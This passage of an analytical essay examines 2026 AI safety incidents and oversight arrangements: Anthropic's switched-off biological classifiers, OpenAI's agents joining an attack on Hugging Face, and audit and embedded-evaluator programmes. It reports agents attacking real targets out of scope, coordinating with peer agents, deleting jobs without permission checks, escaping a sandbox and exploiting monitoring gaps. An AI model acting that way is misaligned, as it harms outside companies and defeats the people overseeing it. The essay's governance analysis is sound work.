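That conclusion is plausible, but the small sample of red-teaming transcripts is a weak point, because a red-teaming job would have given a malicious contractor good cover. If 35 of the 378 had involved misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Anthropic also relied partly on most conversations being short. But the 50,000 people averaged 2,660 exchanges each, or 133 million in total, so someone could have learned a great deal over many short conversations. The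 average may include people who only rated answers, and neither account gives totals for the heaviest users.

Anthropic's February report had rated the relevant risk as very low without considering the human feedback platforms. The company now says that the risk at that time was low rather than very low. It still doubts that anyone was harmed, but the rating also depends on what might have happened. Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it does not know about.

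The published accounts do not identify who discovered the gap, which team had set the switch or who now checks the classifiers on these platforms. In April an outsider told Anthropic about a separate problem on the platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The tip may have led the company to the larger gap, since both problems came to light in the same month, but neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports a connection.

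### The cases compared

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Claude in partner-built tests | Anthropic's classifier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function running the activity | Safety evaluation; training in the earlier episodes | Safety evaluation, with an outside partner | Collection of human feedback, mainly for alignment training |
| Missing safeguard and its owner | Containment and monitoring of research work; teams not named | Network isolation, owned by the partner; monitoring, owned by Anthropic | Biological classifiers, owned by Anthropic; vetting of contractors, owned by vendors |
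| Who noticed | An internal team, then on-call staff; Hugging Face found the break-in itself | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic; team not named |
| Time taken | About 55 days from the first sighting; nine from the start of the break-in | About three months for the April case; about seven for the January one | About eleven months |
| Change in duties | Planned rules for escalation, response and decisions | Partners must verify isolation and monitor tests | The classifiers now run on the platforms; no new owner named |

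### Whether failures gather between functions

All three cases seem to support the claim that failures cluster where one function relies on another's safeguard. In each case, Anthropic or OpenAI had product safeguards that worked reasonably well, but switched them off for an internal purpose. The people doing the work then relied on a different protection that someone else was responsible for: a secure research network, a partner's settings or a vendor's vetting.

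Three cases are too few to establish this as a general rule. AI development involves so many teams that most activities probably depend on a safeguard that someone else provides. If 80% of them do, and failures occur at random, the chance that three failures would all involve such an activity is 0.8^3, or about 51%. If only 30% do, the chance falls to 2.7%. Nobody has published the true share. The public is also more likely to hear about failures that affect other companies or many contractors than about a mistake that one team makes and fixes the same day.

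The claim is also easy to apply too broadly, because almost any failure will look like a problem between functions if one counts every safeguard that might have prevented it. ai.rud.is describes another incident from the Risk Report, in which an employee's agent started other agents without the usual permission checks and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic had no monitoring record of what happened and found out only because the jobs were gone. One could blame the employee's old instructions, which had caused the checks to be skipped, or the team whose monitoring did not cover that employee.

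A stricter test is whether the failure would have lasted as long if one person had been responsible for both the activity and its protection. The classifier gap would probably have been shorter, because that person could have sent one known dangerous request through the platform and seen that nothing blocked it. The failure in the partner-built tests may also have ended sooner, but this is less clear because the person would also have needed the time and tools to read long transcripts. Divided responsibility explains the Hugging Face case least well, because on-call staff had found the run and its message board before the break-in and judged that the run could continue.

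The evaluators' own work also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Someone on the evaluation side had to check for impossible tasks, because better coordination with the infrastructure team would not have removed them.

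### Misaligned models, haste and ordinary security faults

Misalignment is the strongest rival explanation for the two cyber cases. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. Training probably contributed, because OpenAI found that some of its runs had rewarded cheating and unauthorised probing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

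AISI's tests in late July are a useful comparison because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to ai.rud.is, agents took unauthorised action against real targets in ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A closed network would have prevented the harm, but this one was not open by mistake, so the models' tendency to attack outsiders was a problem in its own right.

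The instructions and other protections around a model still make a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and tools reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A single sentence at the start of a many-hour task would therefore probably not have been enough.

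Misalignment doesn't explain why the classifiers stayed off, which didn't require any model to misbehave, or why OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue. But better ownership of safeguards would not have made the models less willing to attack real companies. A developer that treats misalignment and poor ownership of safeguards as alternative explanations will probably fix only one of them.

The evidence for haste is weaker. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after finding that someone had taken over a shared service, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI had rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses, and the public record contains no deadline that forced the decision, though it looks hurried in retrospect. Haste could also explain how Anthropic's classifier setting reached the wrong platforms, but not why it stayed there for eleven months.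 The clearest example came after the harm was done, when Anthropic wanted to disclose its incidents quickly and used a faster search that missed the transcripts containing the January case.

Ordinary security faults also explain a good deal. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one set of login details, Anthropic's partner misconfigured a network, and one setting at Anthropic controlled both blocking and logging. Any software company could make these mistakes, and the usual remedies are to give each job only the access it needs and to use several independent protections. OpenAI's agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, which is a reason to add layers of defence rather than to blame a particular team. But these faults mainly explain how a failure starts. Most companies have some, and the faults that do lasting damage are often ones nobody is looking for.

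Commentators outside OpenAI put more weight on its response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's poor response is probably the best single explanation of why the Hugging Face case became so serious, because stopping the run on 27 June and investigating it properly might have prevented the break-in two weeks later. The same explanation fits Anthropic's cases poorly. As far as the public accounts show, Anthropic's staff received no alert, because nobody was watching the right transcripts and the classifiers' own record-keeping was switched off.

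Missing ownership is a good explanation for why the failures lasted in the two Anthropic cases, but it explains only part of the delay at OpenAI. More detailed investigations could change this assessment. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would work, which could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic provides an initial eight weeks and access to employees, who may share confidential information. The classifier gap needs a more ordinary inquiry into who applied the setting to the contractors' platforms, who approved it, and who was responsible for checking that the classifiers were running.

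## Checking the safety functions themselves

A company can check whether its safeguards are running, and whether the people in charge of them are doing their jobs, before an incident happens. Many large companies assign this checking according to the three lines of defence, a model from corporate risk management.

### The three lines of defence

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, published a paper on the model in 2013 and an update in 2020. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) recommends both. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks from day to day. The second line sets limits on the activity and monitors whether people keep to them. The third line is the internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board of directors, which makes it harder for managers to suppress the auditors' findings.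 At a bank, for example, traders take risks, a risk department caps how much they may lose, and internal auditors check that the department calculates the losses correctly and acts when a trader exceeds the cap.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He argued that the model could help companies find and close gaps in their risk coverage, make their risk management more effective, and help the board oversee management better. The European code of practice divides responsibility for systemic risks in much the same way.

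Alignment training belongs with the people who run the activity, because it is part of building the model. Safety evaluation is harder to place. Evaluators help build the model when they test an early checkpoint of Heron so that the trainers can improve it, but they enforce a limit when they measure the near-final model against a capability threshold. The same person may do both in one month. Red-teamers also have two roles. They help engineers repair a product and then tell the people who decide on release whether the repairs worked.

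The banking comparison fails on measurement. A bank's risk department can set a cap in money and read the losses from the accounts. Heron's evaluators have to invent the measurement first, and they need the trainers' knowledge to get the model to perform at its best. Separating them from the trainers therefore has greater drawbacks than separating a risk department from traders. OpenAI chose less separation when it put research and safety under one executive.

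None of the three functions is internal audit, even when its name suggests otherwise. An internal auditor would investigate the people who carried out an alignment audit, rather than the model, and ask how they chose their scenarios, whether anyone pressed them to change a conclusion, and what management did with the result.

### Criticisms of the model

Many banks failed in the financial crisis of 2008 even though they had risk departments and internal auditors. Defenders of the model can reply that these banks had the three groups on paper but gave the second and third too little independence. That is probably true of some, but this reply makes the model hard to test, because defenders can blame any failure on the company not applying the model properly.

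Another criticism is that each group may relax because it expects the others to catch its mistakes. The extra checks also add little if they rest on the same evidence. If the risk department and the auditors only read the engineers' report, they will all miss any fault the report omits. The reply is that auditors should gather their own evidence, which makes their access to information at least as important as their place in the organisation.

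Extra groups also need coordination, which is difficult, and one of the studies Schuett cites is devoted to it. OpenAI's early warning about its agents was lost between two teams, and a third group would have added another handover. But someone has to examine the handovers, and in this model internal audit does that.

Arndorfer and Minto, banking specialists whom Schuett also cites, think three lines are too few for financial institutions and proposed a fourth, made up of external auditors and bank supervisors. The case for a fourth line is at least as strong for AI developers. A board that receives only internal reports has little to compare them with, and people outside the company bear much of the risk but never see the reports.

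### How internal audit could work at an AI developer

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that the third line could identify ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that it adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on individual auditors' ability to recognise ineffective practices.

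*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a set of practical choices. It started with what auditors should examine, and distinguished audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. A model audit of Heron's biological-weapons classifier would test whether the classifier blocks disguised requests. A system audit would check that it runs on every route to the model and that someone responds when it flags a request. A governance audit would establish who may switch it off and whether that person approved each exception.

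Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most expensive and the quickest to become outdated, because attackers keep finding new methods. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet left known software flaws unpatched. For a developer that can afford only one kind of audit at first, the system audit looks like the best choice, because outside evaluators already test models and a system audit could have found the switched-off classifiers at Anthropic and the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

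The company must then decide who does the work. Its own employees know the systems and can keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may not trust their results. Auditors from the safety teams may also end up checking controls they designed, unless they first spend time away from that work. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, though it has to learn how the company works and may also want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive controls the plan and brings in outside specialists. The choice can change over time, as it did at Monzo, a British online bank that began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

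Deciding how often to audit is harder for AI developers than for most companies. Companies usually audit high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between audits. If a fault like the missing classifiers started at a random time and the next audit always caught it, annual audits would detect it after six months on average, and quarterly audits after about six weeks. A nightly automatic test that sent a known dangerous request along each route would detect it within a day.

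It would be simpler for the owner of the classifier, rather than the auditors, to run the nightly test. If the auditors ran it, someone else would have to check their test, a regress that Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. The auditors could instead confirm once or twice a year that the test covers every route and that its alarms reach a person. Gomez and colleagues also describe quick reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected events. For example, a review after Heron's first escape from a sandbox could establish whether the promised repairs were made.

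Auditors' conclusions depend on what they are allowed to see. Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends, and technical specifications and procedures show how it plans to do it. Interviews, incident records and internal messages show what people actually do, while logs, evaluation results and the model itself show whether the controls work. Gomez and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what documents alone can hide. Boeing had written procedures, but auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

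Giving auditors access to logs and model weights is risky, because a leak could expose the model or ways to defeat its safeguards. A developer can reduce this risk with secure rooms and short, monitored sessions. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it gave Apollo Research time-limited access to the chains of thought of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

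No frontier developer appears to have publicly described an internal audit function that covers catastrophic AI risks. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that anyone was checking companies' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. They also note that internal audit is standard among listed companies, so the parent companies of some developers almost certainly have auditors who examine accounts, legal compliance and ordinary computer security. Anthropic may soon have such auditors too, since it has filed to sell shares to the public, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But an audit department set up for investors might not check whether a classifier runs on a contractor's platform unless the board put that in the audit plan.

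### METR's access at Anthropic

Because there are no internal auditors, outside evaluators have done much of the independent checking, and their access has grown in steps. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed important employees. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought.

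Anthropic went further on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to Reuters, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

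METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. The categories UA.News lists are the same three kinds of material that Reuters says METR may not see, so the redaction rule may partly be a safeguard in case METR sees some of it anyway. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the removed text.

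This is the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge | — |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

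SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. The differences between the tiers affect how much a published review is worth, because if an evaluator needs permission to publish, readers cannot tell whether an unfavourable review was withheld.

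### What METR concluded about Anthropic's Risk Report

METR's review came out on 20 October, five days after the announcement, but Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do it on narrower terms, before Anthropic offered employee-like access. They describe it as relatively lightweight. They looked at the chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings, where Anthropic had rated the risk as low. thezvi says the review questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

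The reviewers had only Anthropic's report, so their agreement is a judgement of the company's reasoning and not an independent measurement of the risk. If nobody at the company had noticed an incident, the report would have left it out and the reviewers could not have found it. Their criticism of the method still carries some weight, because they made it while accepting the conclusion.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November and drew on far more information, including a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data. It covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that risky abilities appear suddenly. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's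 early-warning threshold.

This is the most valuable kind of result an outside evaluator can produce, because a threshold has little effect if the developer alone decides when a model has crossed it. METR's greater access clearly gave it better evidence for its disagreement, but may not have caused the disagreement. The two reviews covered different subjects, and a reviewer with limited access might also have questioned the threshold for automated research.

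The evidence is harder for the public to judge. In a longer report on the same subject, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed the report's conclusions about risk. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that these included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on an important part of the reasoning.

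The terms of the November review allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, far more than the narrow categories it described in October. The difference may be innocent, since the investigation had been going on for a few months and probably started under earlier terms. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The next assessment should show whether the narrower rule applies in practice.

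### OpenAI's version

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators. OpenAI had already tried a limited version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring system, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the computers the researchers used never left the building.

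The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose whether it had. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, so those findings still needed a retest to meet the standard for closing a red-team finding.

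On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for the first phase of a larger programme. The details below come from statements by OpenAI and the assessors, as quoted or summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
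| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

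These are worthwhile investigations. Transluce will examine one of OpenAI's safety functions directly, much as an internal auditor would, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. Apollo's publication rules are unusually clear. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

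The access still falls well short of an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused.

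The rule about unapproved contacts is the most damaging limit. The requirement to confirm information serves a company's legitimate interest in keeping rumours out of the findings, but an employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning will hesitate if the assessor has to tell the company first. Schuett wanted internal auditors to be a safe contact for such employees, and METR's own proposal of 14 October asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

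Recent dismissals make this worse. thezvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors still negotiating for small improvements in access. The three have a grievance against the company, and their dismissals may have been justified. Even so, employees deciding whether to speak to an assessor will probably think about the dismissals.

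OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This reply is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but Altman had promised something specific. thezvi's most serious complaint is that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices, so that assessment is closer to an audit.

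Google and Meta signed the White House accord and took part in METR's pilot exercise early in the year. But public accounts of embedded evaluators mostly concern Anthropic and OpenAI, so outsiders have less information about other developers.

### Objections to embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts told Reuters that this calls the reviewers' independence into question. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has some reason to avoid offending it, though METR's disagreement over the early-warning threshold shows that a chosen evaluator can still contradict the company in public. Ordinary businesses also choose and pay their auditors, but at a listed company in the United States a committee of the board makes that choice, and the auditor works under professional rules that AI evaluation does not have.

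Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire is the hardest to reconcile with a standard like this. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but thezvi thinks its assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work is legitimate and may make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as outside scrutiny.

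The small size of the teams is another problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell noted that regulators assign whole teams to those banks, whose procedures have been examined for decades. He expected METR's staff to use most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents.

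To illustrate the objection, suppose Heron's developer has 400 systems and procedures that matter for safety, eight of which have a serious gap, and six evaluators can examine 40 of them properly in a year. If they choose at random, they have about a 57% chance of finding at least one gap, but on average they will find fewer than one. A small team may therefore discover that the company has a problem without finding most of its problems, and there is a 43% chance that it will report no serious gaps. The evaluators can improve these odds by starting where the danger is greatest. Access to everything still matters because it prevents people inside the company from predicting which 40 the team will choose.

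Control over publication may be the most persistent difficulty. A few days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. Another source told Reuters that information companies treat as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. METR's report on the pace of AI research is an example, because the same facts would help a competitor catch up and show how fast the danger is growing.

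Letting evaluators say that something is missing helps a good deal, but readers still can't check the hidden evidence. A government body with the legal right to see it could check it, as could a second, independent evaluator. The second evaluator would be easier to arrange, and Anthropic's early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, could lead to one.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

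Each arrangement described so far depends on the company's consent, but a law could change that. Illinois' SB 315 includes an audit requirement for AI developers, and California's AB 1405 also deals with AI auditing. The effect of any audit law would depend on who appoints the auditor, whether the auditor can examine models that the company uses only internally, and whether employees can speak in private. An audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework would fill the gap that thezvi sees in OpenAI's programme. It would not establish whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with a vague framework could easily pass.

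The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026, is voluntary. OpenAI said in its November announcement that the new assessments support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported. thezvi finds that plausible, and notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. In Anthropic's words, the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a developer could keep its pledge by hiring specialists to test one model for a few weeks, without ever letting anyone examine how the company makes safety decisions.
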